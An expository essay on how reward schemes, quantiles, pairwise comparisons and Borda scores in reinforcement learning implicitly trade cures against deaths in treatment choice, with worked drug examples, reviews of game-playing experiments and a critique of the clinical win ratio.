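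The trade-off arises when the program counts wins. Avoiding a death counts as one win, and so does leaving a surviving patient slightly better off on both measures. A dose that killed the patient in one pair and did slightly better in the other nine would win by nine to one. This may not have happened often in the simulation, because a higher dose usually improved one measure and worsened the other, so survival decided many of the pairs. In a disease where one drug was gentler and more effective for most patients but occasionally fatal, the same method could favor that drug even if it caused many deaths.

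### Recent rewards for treatment programs

*Enhancing Personalized Bladder Cancer Treatment Through Reinforcement Learning* (Chawla, Garg and Singh, 2026) gives a reward of 10 points when tumours shrink and another 10 when their number falls, and subtracts the same amounts when these measures get worse. It also subtracts 10 points for a recurrence, 100 for a death from bladder cancer and 5 for a death from any other cause. With a discount factor of 0.99, between five and six rounds of improvement on both measures offset a death from bladder cancer, however small the improvements are.

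The 5-point penalty is strange because it makes dying of another cause half as bad as a recurrence. Chawla and colleagues may have wanted to avoid blaming the treatment for unrelated deaths. But if a treatment had fatal side effects, a program might give those deaths the same 5-point penalty.

It is also unclear whether the penalties affected the program's choices, because the training formula that Chawla and colleagues give includes only changes in tumour size and number, and their simulation predicts only those two measures. They defend a simple reward by arguing that doctors can understand it, and they left out side effects and quality of life because their data did not cover them. A short list of scores does let anyone check the exchange rates, but that helps only if the program learns from those scores.

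*Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) assigns 120 points to each treatment cycle with a complete response to the drug, 60 to a partial response, 30 to stable disease and −60 to worsening disease. Two stable cycles therefore offset one in which the cancer worsens. The program adds these points to separate scores for tumour size, weight, side effects and death. Because stable disease earns points every cycle, a longer course can produce a higher total even if the patient never improves.

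Other researchers use time as the reward instead of points. *Precision Medicine*, a set of lecture slides by Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021), describes a later lung-cancer trial design by Zhao and colleagues in which the total reward is how long the patient survives. The designers don't have to invent a number for death, since death reduces the total by the months the patient would otherwise have lived. This is an improvement because a month of life means the same thing to the designer, the doctor and the patient.

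Averaging survival still trades some patients' lives against others'. A treatment that kills 60% of patients at once and gives the rest 30 months averages 12 months, so it scores higher than a treatment that gives everyone 11 months. The length of the study can change this ranking, because the reward stops increasing when follow-up ends. If follow-up ends at 24 months, the first treatment averages only 9.6 months and the program selects the safer one.

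*Enhancing Treatment Decisions for Advanced Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* uses progression-free survival, the time until the cancer progresses or the patient dies. This is a standard measure in cancer trials, but it gives the same score to a patient who dies in the sixth month and a patient whose cancer starts growing again that month but who lives another two years.

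## Dominance and quantiles: criteria that use only the order

Every reward scheme discussed so far implies a rate at which cures offset deaths, even if its designer didn't choose that rate. Ordinal criteria rank lotteries without assigning numbers to the outcomes. The simplest, stochastic dominance, makes no assumption that anyone could dispute, but it cannot decide between certain illness and a gamble on a cure. Criteria that can decide between them reintroduce a trade-off.

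### Better at every level

One lottery *stochastically dominates* another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of that outcome or a better one. A treatment that cures 70% of patients and kills 30% dominates one that cures 60% and kills 40%, because its patients are more likely both to survive and to be cured.

Dominance holds exactly when every reward scheme that respects the order gives the first lottery at least as high an expected reward. To see why, number the outcomes from 1 (worst) to n (best), write u₁, u₂, …, uₙ for their rewards, and write Gₖ for the chance of reaching outcome k or better. A lottery always earns at least u₁. It earns a further u₂ − u₁ if the outcome is level 2 or better, a further u₃ − u₂ if it is level 3 or better, and so on, so

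expected reward = u₁ + (u₂ − u₁)G₂ + (u₃ − u₂)G₃ + … + (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)Gₙ.

Because all the gaps between rewards are positive, if one lottery's G is at least as large as another's at every level, each term in its sum is at least as large, and so is its expected reward. Conversely, if a lottery is less likely than another to reach some level k, a designer can give the other the higher expected reward by putting a large gap just below level k and tiny gaps everywhere else.

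Some plausible criteria conflict with dominance. One that Weng considers ranks lotteries by their most common outcome. Suppose one treatment kills 40% of patients and leaves 60% ill, and another kills 39%, leaves 30% ill and cures 31%. The second dominates the first, but its most common outcome is death, while the first's is illness, so this criterion ranks the first higher.

Dominance is harder to define when some outcomes have no agreed order, such as survival with low toxicity and survival with a small tumour. Fürnkranz and colleagues adapt a definition by Massey (1987). They suggest comparing treatments, for each outcome, on the chance of a result at least as good. This test is too weak, because a treatment that kills half its patients can dominate one that kills nobody. Suppose the first treatment gives half the patients low toxicity and the other half a small tumour, while the second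 gives half of them both benefits and kills the rest. Each gives a 50% chance of low toxicity and a 50% chance of a small tumour, but only the second ever gives both, so the second dominates. Adding a check on the chance of survival would prevent this.

### Where dominance gives no answer

Suppose a patient can either stay ill for certain or take a gamble that cures with probability p and otherwise kills. Staying ill guarantees survival but rules out a cure, while the gamble gives probability p of each. Unless p is 0 or 1, staying ill gives a better chance of survival and the gamble gives a better chance of a cure. Neither option therefore dominates, whether the gamble's chance of a cure is 0.1% or 99.9%.

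Weng concludes that dominance alone would rule out too few policies to be a usable criterion. When neither option dominates, a program must still act, so its default determines the trade-off. A hospital that treats only when treating dominates not treating will refuse every drug that ever kills a patient. If it instead withholds treatment only when not treating dominates, it will accept a drug that cures one patient in a thousand and kills the others.

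### Why every complete rule has a threshold

Any rule that always chooses between certain illness and the gamble has a break-even probability, provided that raising p, the chance of a cure, never turns an acceptance into a refusal. The rule must refuse the gamble when p is 0, because death is then certain, and accept it when p is 1, because a cure is then certain. Its decision therefore changes exactly once between 0 and 1, and the break-even probability is the point where it changes. This holds even if the rule contains no numbers for the outcomes.

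This argument uses only one of the axioms in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, completeness, so it covers people with Allais's preferences and even rules with cyclic preferences. Without continuity, a rule may switch from refusing to accepting even though no gamble is exactly as good as staying ill. The switch may also come at a probability of 0 or 1. For example, a rule that refuses every risk of death has a break-even probability of 1.

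Joppen and Fürnkranz's hope of ranking outcomes "without an implicit trade-off" is therefore reasonable for the ranking itself, but not for a complete rule that uses the ranking to make choices. Such a rule can at most put the threshold at an extreme. The threshold determines only one kind of choice, so two rules with the same threshold can still lead to different choices among other treatments.

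### Medians and other quantiles

A *quantile criterion* ranks lotteries by the outcome at a fixed point of the distribution. If we line up 100 patients from the worst outcome to the best, the median is the outcome in the middle, and the 0.25-quantile is the outcome a quarter of the way along. For a treatment that kills 20 patients, leaves 10 ill and cures 70, the median is a cure and the 0.25-quantile is staying ill.

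The quantile is ambiguous at some values of τ. At τ = 0.2, for example, it falls between patient 20, who is dead, and patient 21, who is ill. The *lower τ-quantile* is the worst outcome for which the chance of that outcome or a worse one is at least τ, which here is death. The *upper τ-quantile* is the best outcome for which the chance of that outcome or a better one is at least 1 − τ, which here is staying ill. Weng lets the designer decide how to combine them, so a pessimist might use the lower quantile and an optimist the upper one.

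Changing the outcomes' numerical labels without changing their order doesn't change which outcome is the median or any other quantile. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states this property for finite lists of numbers. *Quantiles Equivariance* (2010) shows that it can fail for discontinuous transformations of a continuous range of outcomes, but it always holds for a finite set of ordered outcomes.

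### Which other rules survive relabelling

Few other rules have this property. *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) reviews proven results on rules that summarise a list of values by a single value on the same scale. The main results assume that the values can lie anywhere in an open interval (a range of numbers without its endpoints) and that relabelling the inputs always relabels the output in the same way.

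Sergei Ovchinnikov showed that such a rule must return one of the values in the list, and that only the order of the values determines which one. Marichal showed that if raising a value can also never lower the result, the rule must consist only of minimums and maximums. Ovchinnikov had proved earlier, in a more general setting, that requiring continuity instead has the same effect. If it also makes no difference which patient has which outcome, the only rules left are quantiles, which return the k-th smallest value for some fixed k.

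Christopher Chambers proved a similar theorem for lotteries in 2009, which Bellini and Peri (2021) restate in *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles*. It concerns rules that assign every lottery over a bounded range of numbers a value on the same scale. Such a rule must be a lower or upper quantile if it respects dominance, is preserved under every continuous order-preserving transformation of the number line, and meets a technical continuity condition.

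The first step of the proof shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose the rule gave a gamble between 0 and 1 a value of 0.6. We could stretch the scale so that 0 and 1 stay fixed and 0.6 moves to 0.7. The gamble would be unchanged, but its value would have to move to 0.7, which is a contradiction. The rule must therefore value the gamble at exactly 0 or exactly 1, and as the chance of winning rises, the value has to jump from 0 to 1. The theorem allows the jump at any probability.

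These theorems are relevant if we want one rule that works for any set of ordered labels. They don't quite apply to a single ranking of cured, ill and dead, because the only order-preserving way to map those three labels onto themselves is to leave them unchanged. Requiring a rule to be unaffected by such changes therefore doesn't restrict it. The theorems also assume that the rule evaluates each lottery separately, so they don't cover rules that compare two lotteries directly.

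Quantiles respect dominance and depend only on the order. Weng describes these as their two main attractions, citing Chambers and a 2010 axiomatic study of quantile maximisation by Marzena Rostek. Neither property is a reason to prefer one quantile to another.

*Multiple Adjusted Quantiles* (2023) derives quantiles from a different set of axioms, one of which is easier to dispute. Under this axiom, if the outcomes of two lotteries improve and worsen together, being able to choose between them after seeing the results is worth no more than the better lottery. Suppose half of all patients have a mild form of a disease and half a severe form. A drug cures the mild form but kills patients with the severe form, and untreated patients stay ill. A doctor who knows which form each patient has can cure half the patients and kill nobody. By the lower median, this is worth no more than leaving everyone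 ill, and most doctors would surely disagree.

### The trade-off in a quantile

The break-even probability of a quantile rule is 1 − τ. Suppose a gamble leads to a cure with probability p and death otherwise. Its lower τ-quantile is death if 1 − p is at least τ, and a cure otherwise, so the rule refuses the gamble when p is at most 1 − τ and accepts it when p is higher. The upper quantile has the same threshold but accepts the gamble when p equals 1 − τ.

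For the median, the threshold is 1/2, the same as for rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Choosing τ = 0.1 raises it to a 90% chance of a cure, or nine cures for every death, and τ = 0.01 raises it to 99%, or 99 cures for every death. With three outcomes, the designer still has to choose one number, as with rewards.

With n > 3 levels, a quantile rule still has only one parameter, τ, while a reward scheme has n − 2. Because the quantile rule ignores the distances between levels, it applies the same threshold to any three levels in the ranking. A designer who sets τ = 0.01 because deaths are so serious will also require a 99% chance of success before a patient with a mild headache may risk a slightly worse one.

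### What a quantile ignores

The hypothetical drugs in the table show a more serious problem. The last column gives the average reward when a cure counts as 1, staying ill as 0 and death as −1.

| | Cured | Still ill | Dead | Lower median | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 1 | 99% | 0% | 1% | Cured | 0.98 |
| Drug 2 | 51% | 0% | 49% | Cured | 0.02 |
| Drug 3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | Ill | 0.49 |
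| Drug 4 | 49% | 2% | 49% | Ill | 0.00 |

The median ranks drugs 1 and 2 as equal, although drug 1 kills 1% of patients and drug 2 kills 49%. It also ranks drug 2 above drug 3, which kills none. The average reward puts drug 3 well ahead of drug 2, even though both criteria have a break-even probability of 1/2. Someone who adopted the median to avoid assigning an arbitrary number to death could end up with a program that chooses deadlier drugs.

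Lowering the quantile to τ = 0.01 changes the ranking but doesn't remove the problem. Drug 1 now counts as "dead" because it kills 1% of patients, and drugs 2 and 4 also count as "dead". The rule ranks drug 3 above all of them, but it still treats 1% deaths the same as 49%.

A quantile doesn't change when probability moves among the outcomes above it, or among those below it. Bellini and Peri call this property *locality*. Weng counts it as a form of robustness, since extreme values have no influence. This is often useful in statistics, because an extreme value may be a recording error. But a death in a medical trial usually isn't an error, and it is the outcome the designer most wants the program to take into account.

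Ties between a lottery and one that dominates it are easier to fix. Weng suggests first finding the best quantile, then maximising the share of outcomes better than it. Taken literally, this doesn't separate drugs 1 and 2, because no outcome is better than a cure. Instead, maximising the share of outcomes at least as good as the quantile selects drug 1.

Another remedy is to let the tolerated probability depend on the outcome. Bellini and Peri study such rules, which come from finance and are called Λ-quantiles. For example, a hospital might rate a drug "dead" if it kills at least 2% of patients, "ill" if it kills fewer but leaves at least half of patients dead or ill, and "cured" otherwise. This rule puts drug 1 first, drug 3 second and the other two last, which is much more sensible. Because the tolerance rises as outcomes improve, the rule lacks locality, and a few extra deaths can change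 its result.

The designer now has to choose two numbers for three outcomes, one more than a reward scheme needs. Fewer transformations of the scale also preserve the rule. According to *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* (2026), under mild conditions only those that leave the tolerance at every point of the scale unchanged do so. If the hospital relabels its outcomes, it has to attach the 2% limit to the new label for death.

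### Finding the best policy

For tasks with many decisions, Weng again describes a policy by how often each grade of reward occurs, but now takes a quantile of that distribution. He finds the best policy with linear programming, a standard way to maximise or minimise a weighted sum under constraints.

Suppose each month of treatment is good, bearable or bad, and the aim is the best lower 0.1-quantile. The program first finds the smallest achievable share of bad months. If this is 4%, which is below 10%, some policy has a quantile better than "bad". The program then finds the smallest achievable share of months that are bad or bearable. If this is 35%, no policy has a quantile of "good", so the best achievable quantile is "bearable", and the policy with 4% bad months achieves it. Weng proves that, for a given starting state, some optimal policy takes the same action every time it visits a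 given state.

This method measures shares of time, so it doesn't distinguish between every patient having a few bad months and a few patients having only bad months. Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, instead rank whole courses of events. For the upper quantile, they pick a target outcome, give a reward of 1 to courses that reach it or do better and 0 to the rest, and find the policy with the highest chance of a reward of 1. If that chance is at least 1 − τ, they try a higher target, and otherwise a lower one. Each round halves the range of targets, so a thousand possible outcomes take about ten rounds.

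The method also shows which numbers a quantile rule ends up using. If the target is a cure, staying ill and dying both earn 0, so a program that maximises the chance of a cure would choose a drug that cures 60% of patients and kills 40% over one that cures 59% and leaves the rest ill.

Gilbert and colleagues mainly measured the method's computing time, using random problems with up to 2,250 states and a model of a data centre that decides how many servers to switch on. On another random problem, the policy with the best average reward had only a small chance of a high reward, while the policy with the best 0.1-quantile achieved the highest reward obtainable with 90% probability. All the experiments used numerical rewards, so they show that the algorithm works, but not how it performs when only a ranking is available.

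These methods require the probabilities in advance. In *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert and Weng (2016) proposed what they believed was the first algorithm for learning a quantile-maximising policy by trial and error. Szörényi and colleagues had already studied quantiles in bandit problems, where a program repeatedly picks one of several options and gets an immediate result each time. In Gilbert and Weng's algorithm, the program learns to reach a target, and slowly raises the target if it succeeds often enough or lowers it if it doesn't.

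Gilbert and Weng tested the algorithm on a model of the television quiz *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, in which a contestant can leave with the winnings or risk most of them on another question. With τ = 0.3, the program should find the best result that a contestant can secure with 70% probability. Over 10 million steps, the target settled near the fourth-lowest result in the ranking, and the estimated chance of reaching it settled near 70%. The program's actual success rate stayed slightly lower because it kept trying random actions to learn. They did not compare the learned policy with one that maximises average winnings, so the test is stronger evidence for the algorithm than for the criterion.

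### Changing plans halfway

Quantiles violate independence, so a plan that is best at the start may no longer be best later. Weng gives an example with the median, which we can adapt to medicine. For one disease, a bold treatment cures 52% of patients and kills 48%, while a cautious one leaves 62% ill and kills 38%. The bold treatment has the better median outcome.

Now suppose the doctor must plan the treatment before a test result arrives. The patient has a 50% chance of having a different disease, which kills 60% of patients and leaves 40% ill whatever the doctor does. If the doctor plans the bold treatment for the first disease, the overall risk of death is 54%, so the median outcome is death. Planning the cautious treatment lowers the risk to 49%, so the median outcome is staying ill. The doctor should therefore plan the cautious treatment, but will want to switch to the bold one if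 the test shows the first disease.

Gilbert and colleagues describe three responses: a program can choose again at every step, keep to its original plan, or look for a compromise between the two. They prefer keeping to the plan because choosing again can lead to results that are worse by the program's own standard.

For example, suppose a severely ill patient can take two drugs in succession, each with a 4% risk of death. If the patient survives, the first drug makes the illness mild and the second cures it. With τ = 0.05, each drug is acceptable on its own, so a program that chooses again at each step will give both. But the total risk of death is then 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so the 0.05-quantile of the whole course is death. The same rule, applied at the start to the whole course, ranks giving both drugs below giving no treatment.

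The best plan at the start is to give only the first drug. Keeping to it means refusing the second drug to patients who have survived the first, because of a risk that has already passed. A program that maximises expected reward avoids this problem, since earlier risks don't change how it ranks the remaining options.

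## Choosing what is more often better: pairwise comparison of lotteries

A quantile depends on one point of a distribution. That is why the median cannot separate a drug that cures 99% of patients and kills 1% from one that cures 51% and kills 49%. Another ordinal criterion takes every outcome into account. Pick one patient at random from those who had treatment A and another, independently, from those who had treatment B, and see which of them did better. Under the *pairwise-win criterion*, A is the better treatment if its patient comes out ahead more often than behind. Ties count as half a win for each side, so A is better if the following figure is above 1/2:

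Pr(A ≻ B) = Pr(A's patient does better) + ½ × Pr(both do equally well).

The treatment heals 70 patients in 100, leaves 10 as they were and kills 20. Compared with no treatment, it does better with probability 0.7 and ties with probability 0.1, so it scores 0.7 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.75. Because this is above ½, a program using this criterion would choose the treatment.

The criterion respects stochastic dominance, and it ranks the safer of the two drugs clearly ahead, with a score of 0.74 against the other. It also ranks the drug that kills 49% of patients below one that cures 49% and leaves the rest ill, whereas the median reverses that order.

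### A fixed threshold

Suppose a gamble cures a patient with probability p and kills them otherwise. Compared with certain illness, the gamble gives the better outcome with probability p, so its break-even probability under the pairwise-win criterion is 1/2. A designer can move the threshold of a reward scheme by changing a reward value, and that of a quantile rule by changing τ, but the pairwise-win criterion has no parameter to adjust.

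Joppen and Fürnkranz call it understandable that their simpler algorithm tolerates 49% deaths, because a ranking alone gives no reason to weigh a death more heavily than a cure. Although they object to numerical rewards because they are biased, they acknowledge that asking only for ranks leaves less room to adjust rewards but "induces a fixed bias".

Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 also have a break-even probability of 1/2, but they don't always lead to the same choice. Compare the treatment above, which we can call the harsh drug, with a gentle one:

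| | Cured | Still ill | Dead | Average of 1/0/−1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh drug | 70% | 10% | 20% | 0.5 |
| Gentle drug | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.6 |

The harsh drug's patient does better in 28% of pairs and worse in 26%, and the rest are ties. The pairwise-win criterion therefore favours the harsh drug, which cures 10 more patients in 100 and kills 20 more. A designer who adopted the criterion to avoid picking an arbitrary number for death would give deaths less weight here than the customary −1 does.

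This follows from how each harsh-drug patient's outcome affects the comparisons. If the patient is cured instead of staying ill, a tie with an ill gentle-drug patient becomes a win and a loss to a cured one becomes a tie, so the patient gains half a win in every pair. If the patient stays ill instead of dying, only the losses to ill patients change, becoming ties. Since 40% of the gentle drug's patients are ill, the patient gains 0.2 of a win on average. Two extra cures therefore make up for five extra deaths in this comparison.

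### Where the numbers come from

Comparing the harsh drug with the gentle one thus gave the harsh drug's outcomes numerical values. Weng explains the general result, in which each outcome's reward is the chance that a chosen reference lottery produces that outcome or a worse one. The expected reward of any other lottery is then its chance of doing at least as well as the reference. Weng credits the criterion to Castagnoli and Li Calzi, who showed in 1996 that it is formally identical to expected utility.

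In this version, ties count as full wins. The table shows the break-even probability that follows from four reference lotteries, and what it would be if ties counted as half wins.

| Reference lottery | Ties count in full | Ties count half |
|---|---|---|
| Cured, ill and dead equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5% cured, 50% ill, 45% dead | 10/11 | 0.63 |
| Everyone ill | 1 | 1/2 |
| Everyone cured | 0 | 0 |

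The top row gives Weng's interpretation of equal spacing. A designer who sets rewards of 1, 0 and −1 in effect asks the program to do as well as possible against a patient whose outcome is drawn at random from the three. Rewards of 1, 0 and −10 correspond to the reference in the next row, which has ten ill patients for every cured one.

The row with certain illness as the reference shows how much the scoring of ties can matter. If a tie counts as a full win, a patient who stays ill already matches the reference, so a cure adds nothing and the program only minimizes deaths. If a tie counts as half a win, one cure offsets one death.

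Weng suggests taking the reference from a particular outcome, a course of events or an existing policy, though he says the right choice may not be obvious. A hospital could use the results of its present treatment. But if that treatment cures few people and leaves many ill, the program will give great weight to avoiding deaths, and it is hard to see why the present cure rate should determine how bad a death is.

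When a program compares two options directly, each serves as the reference for the other, so the numbers can change from one pair to the next. With three outcomes and ties counting half, the result is still simple. Some algebra shows that one lottery beats another exactly when it has the higher value of

Pr(not the worst outcome) / Pr(not the best outcome).

For medical treatments, this is the share of patients who survive divided by the share who are not cured. It is 1 for no treatment, 1/0.4 = 2.5 for the gentle drug and 0.8/0.3 ≈ 2.67 for the harsh one. A designer can therefore put every treatment on a single scale without assigning rewards. But because the scale is a ratio rather than an average, the exchange rate between cures and deaths depends on the starting point. One extra cure offsets one extra death when starting from no treatment, while 0.4 extra cures are enough when starting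 from the gentle drug.

The ratio also violates independence, so plans can change halfway, as they can with quantiles. Suppose a treatment cures 55% of patients and kills 45%. Its ratio is 1.22, against 1 for leaving them ill, so treatment is preferred. But if half the patients instead have a disease that is always fatal, the ratio before diagnosis is 0.38 for a plan to treat the others and 0.5 for a plan not to, so the plan not to treat is preferred.

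### Adding an option that nobody would choose

To choose among more than two options, Joppen and Fürnkranz use the *Borda score*, which also turns up in work on training language models from human comparisons. It takes its name from a voting method and equals an option's average chance of beating each of the others. With n options,

B(a) = (sum of Pr(a ≻ b) over every other option b) / (n − 1).

An option's score amounts to a comparison with a reference lottery that picks one of the other options at random, so the score depends on which options are available. Joppen and Fürnkranz point out that an action's score depends on the results of all the other actions, but they don't discuss how this can affect a choice.

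Take the treatment that cures 55% and kills 45%. If the only alternative is to leave patients ill, the treatment scores 0.55 and no treatment 0.45, so the program treats. Now add a drug that always kills. The treatment beats it when it cures and ties with it otherwise, which gives 0.55 + ½ × 0.45 = 0.775. Leaving patients ill beats it every time. The Borda scores become

treatment: (0.55 + 0.775) / 2 = 0.6625

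no treatment: (0.45 + 1) / 2 = 0.725,

and the program now leaves everyone ill. No doctor would give the lethal drug, and its existence says nothing about the disease or the treatment. Half the comparisons are now with a dead patient, though, and against a dead patient it is as good to be ill as to be cured. Survival therefore counts for more than it did before.

In a video game, a program using the Borda score could become less likely to choose a risky jump merely because several other available moves would kill the character. Expected reward doesn't have this defect, because each option's average depends only on its own outcomes.

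With three outcomes, a designer can avoid the problem by dropping the average and choosing the option that beats each of the others. The ratio guarantees that such an option exists unless there is an exact tie, and adding the lethal drug doesn't change the ratios of the other two. With four or more outcomes, there may be no such option.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose patients can be cured, improved, ill or dead, in that order, and there are three drugs:

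| | Cured | Improved | Ill | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drug | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixed drug | 45% | 0% | 55% | 0% |
| Risky drug | 52% | 0% | 0% | 48% |

The steady drug beats the mixed one, because 55% of the mixed drug's patients stay ill. The mixed drug beats the risky one with a score of about 0.60, mainly because the risky one kills so often. But the risky drug beats the steady one, because it cures 52% of patients and the steady drug cures nobody. A doctor who always switched to the drug that is more often better would keep cycling through all three.

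*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities*, by Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues, illustrates the same problem with three dice. The first rolls 4 with probability 5/6 and otherwise 1, the second rolls 3 with probability 5/6 and otherwise 6, and the third rolls 2 or 5 with equal probability. The first usually beats the second, the second usually beats the third, and the third usually beats the first. Whichever die a player chooses, an opponent who knows the choice can pick one that usually beats it.

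Gilbert and colleagues solve this problem using game theory. Two players each choose a policy, and the one whose policy produces the better outcome wins. This game always has a solution in which players choose policies at random with certain probabilities, and no other policy beats that mixture more often than it loses to it. For the dice, the probabilities are 3/13, 3/13 and 7/13. Gilbert and colleagues give an algorithm that learns such a mixture by trial and error, and prove that it can get arbitrarily close to the solution.

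For the three drugs, the same calculation assigns about 58% of patients to the steady drug, 12% to the mixed drug and 30% to the risky drug. Few doctors would accept this, because roughly 14 patients in 100 would die, although all of them would improve on the steady drug.

The Borda score also resolves the cycle. The mixed drug scores highest, at 0.52, just ahead of the steady drug. But if the hospital then removes the risky drug from its list, the steady drug wins. Resolving cycles this way therefore makes the choice depend once again on options that nobody was going to use.

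For some tasks, being more often better is the right aim. Gilbert and colleagues describe a racing driver who must balance speed against the risk of leaving the track. The usual approach sets a large penalty for elimination and a small one for each second, and the choice of penalties greatly affects how the program drives. If the driver only wants to beat rivals on the same track, the pairwise-win criterion needs no penalties, because it doesn't matter by how much a driver wins or loses. In medicine, patients are not competing with one another, so the criterion needs another justification.

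The theory behind their algorithm, due to the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, includes both expected reward and the pairwise-win criterion as special cases. It assigns each pair of outcomes a number for how strongly one is preferable to the other, and someone has to choose these numbers. If each number is the difference between the two outcomes' rewards, the theory reduces to expected reward. If it is 1 for any better outcome and −1 for any worse one, the theory gives the pairwise-win criterion, under which the step from dead to cured counts as much as the step from ill to improved.

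### Results in video games

Joppen and Fürnkranz tested Monte Carlo tree search with the Borda score in place of each move's average result. They wanted to correct the overcautious play of ordinary tree search in their jumping game, but they acknowledge that one could reverse the example so that averaging leads to the right choice.

The ordinal version can also be the more cautious one. In their example of two actions simulated three times each, averaging favours the action with the single high score, but pairwise comparison favours the steadier action, which does better in six of the nine possible pairs. In the 2019 version of the paper, they conclude that the right way to compare actions depends on the problem.

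The experiments used seven video games, including a version of *Zelda* and a shooter in the style of *Space Invaders*. Each program could simulate 250, 500, 1,000 or 10,000 steps before choosing a move, so the seven games and four limits gave 28 test problems. For each problem, Joppen and Fürnkranz tried 36 settings of each tree-search program, played 40 games with each setting, and reported the best setting. The ordinal program had an average rank of 1.6, compared with 2.5 for ordinary tree search, a statistically significant difference. The competition-winning program YOLOBOT averaged 2.6, their earlier preference-based search 3.5, and the version that mixes the average with the best result 4.7.

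Their detailed results show that the ordinal program's advantage over ordinary tree search lies mostly in its scores, although their conclusion also mentions higher win rates. The ordinal program won more often on seven problems and less often on six. The win rates were equal on the other fifteen, and the ordinal program scored more points on all of them. Across all 28 problems, the two programs won an average of 82% and 81% of their games.

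The experiment's reward scale may explain part of this. Ordinary tree search needs a reward between 0 and 1, so Joppen and Fürnkranz assigned lost games to the bottom third of that range, games still in progress to the middle third and won games to the top third. The points scored determined the position within each third. If a game's possible scores span 10,000 points, an extra 100 points adds only 1/300 to the reward. A pairwise comparison records only which result is better, so a 100-point difference counts as much as a larger one.

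An earlier test counts somewhat against this explanation. In the 2019 version, a program that stretched the rewards at each position to fill the range seen so far ranked no better than ordinary tree search. But a single death among the simulations would widen that range and make the differences in score small again.

Joppen and Fürnkranz acknowledge that their reward scheme is only one of many possible ones, and that a different one would probably improve the numerical program. The experiment therefore shows only that ordinal search beat one plausible set of numerical rewards. The 28 problems are also just seven hand-picked games at four search budgets each, so they provide less evidence than 28 independent problems would.

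The result is still useful because a designer who has only a ranking of game positions can get good play without tuning a reward scheme. With short simulations and at least some exploration, every setting of the ordinal program ranked above the best setting of ordinary tree search. Updating a Borda score took 3 to 20 times as long as updating an average, but this slowed the program as a whole by much less.

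### Learning from grades

*Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* applies the same idea to programs that learn by trial and error. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a running estimate of the total reward that follows each action. The ordinal version instead records how often each grade of reward follows, giving less weight to later rewards. It then chooses the action whose grades have the highest average chance of beating those of the other actions. The deep version uses neural networks to predict these records for situations the program has not encountered.

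The tests used two standard tasks. In CartPole, the program moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and in Acrobot it swings a jointed arm up to a target height. On CartPole, ordinal Q-learning reached the maximum score of 200 sooner than standard Q-learning. On Acrobot, it learned more slowly at first but was about as good after 10,000 attempts. The deep versions of the two methods also performed broadly alike after enough training.

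The ordinal programs looked much better when compared with a standard program with altered rewards. On Acrobot, for example, the deep ordinal program succeeded almost every time after long training, while the standard one succeeded about 60% of the time. The paper presents the altered rewards as a stand-in for tasks where nobody has carefully designed the rewards.

The alteration subtracted the lowest reward from every reward and divided the results by 100. This keeps the distances between rewards in the same proportions, so it would not change any decision about a single gamble. It can still make learning harder because the numbers become tiny, and the subtraction can matter when attempts differ in length. The comparison is good evidence that ordinal methods don't depend on the size of the numbers, but it does not test whether they make better choices when the spacing between rewards is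 uncertain. The paper also assumes that every action has one certain result, so gambles can rarely arise.

The paper's introduction objects to letting several cured patients make up for a dead one, but the algorithm still allows this because it pools the grades from different steps before comparing them. Ignoring the discount, nine good months followed by a death would beat ten fair months in 90% of comparisons. A long enough run of good months can therefore outweigh a death, as it can when rewards are added.

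### The win ratio in clinical trials

Medical researchers use pairwise comparisons to judge treatments. Heart disease trials often combine several events, such as death and hospital admission, into one measure. The usual analysis uses each patient's first event, which is often one of the less serious ones. *The win ratio* (Wang, Ariti and colleagues, 2011) presents a method meant to give priority to the serious events.

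Even and Josse (2025), in *Rethinking the Win Ratio*, describe a typical version. Researchers pair a treated patient with an untreated one. If one dies while both are under observation, the other wins. If neither dies in that time, the one who has a stroke later or not at all wins. If neither has a stroke, the one with fewer hospital admissions for heart failure wins. If they have the same number of admissions, the pair is a tie. The *win ratio* is the number of pairs the treated patient wins divided by the number the untreated patient wins, so a value above 1 favours the treatment.

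*The win ratio in cardiology trials* reports that the method has become steadily more popular since 2012, and that researchers can also use it for repeated events and quality-of-life scores. According to Even and Josse, the win ratio appears in guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration on trials with several outcomes.

Even and Josse, for example, cite a win ratio of 1.38 for EMPULSE, a trial of the drug empagliflozin in heart failure. Treated patients won 138 pairs for every 100 they lost, or 58% of the pairs that had a winner. The ratio is easy to understand, but it doesn't show which events decided the pairs.

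Those details matter because the order of events applies only within a pair. Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023), in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, object that the method gives every component the same weight. A win because the other patient died counts as much as a win because the other patient went into hospital once more. Suppose, in an invented trial, that 100 pairs divide as follows:

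| Deciding event | Treated patient wins | Treated patient loses |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 4 | 8 |
| Hospital admission | 51 | 32 |
| Total | 55 | 40 |

The remaining five pairs are ties. The win ratio is 55/40, or about 1.38, even though the treated patient died first in twice as many pairs as the untreated patient did. Checking deaths first therefore doesn't give them priority in the final result. The learning method of Fürnkranz and colleagues, which also compares survival first and then counts wins, has the same weakness.

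Publishing the wins and losses for each event would expose the problem. *Treatment effects in contemporary cardiovascular pharmacotherapy*, an overview from 2026, describes how Bompoint and colleagues did something similar for ADVANCE, a trial in people with diabetes. They found that deaths from cardiovascular disease and kidney damage accounted for most of the treatment's benefit. The overview adds that the chosen order of events may be a limitation. Most people would put death first, but it is less clear whether a mild stroke should come before three hospital admissions.

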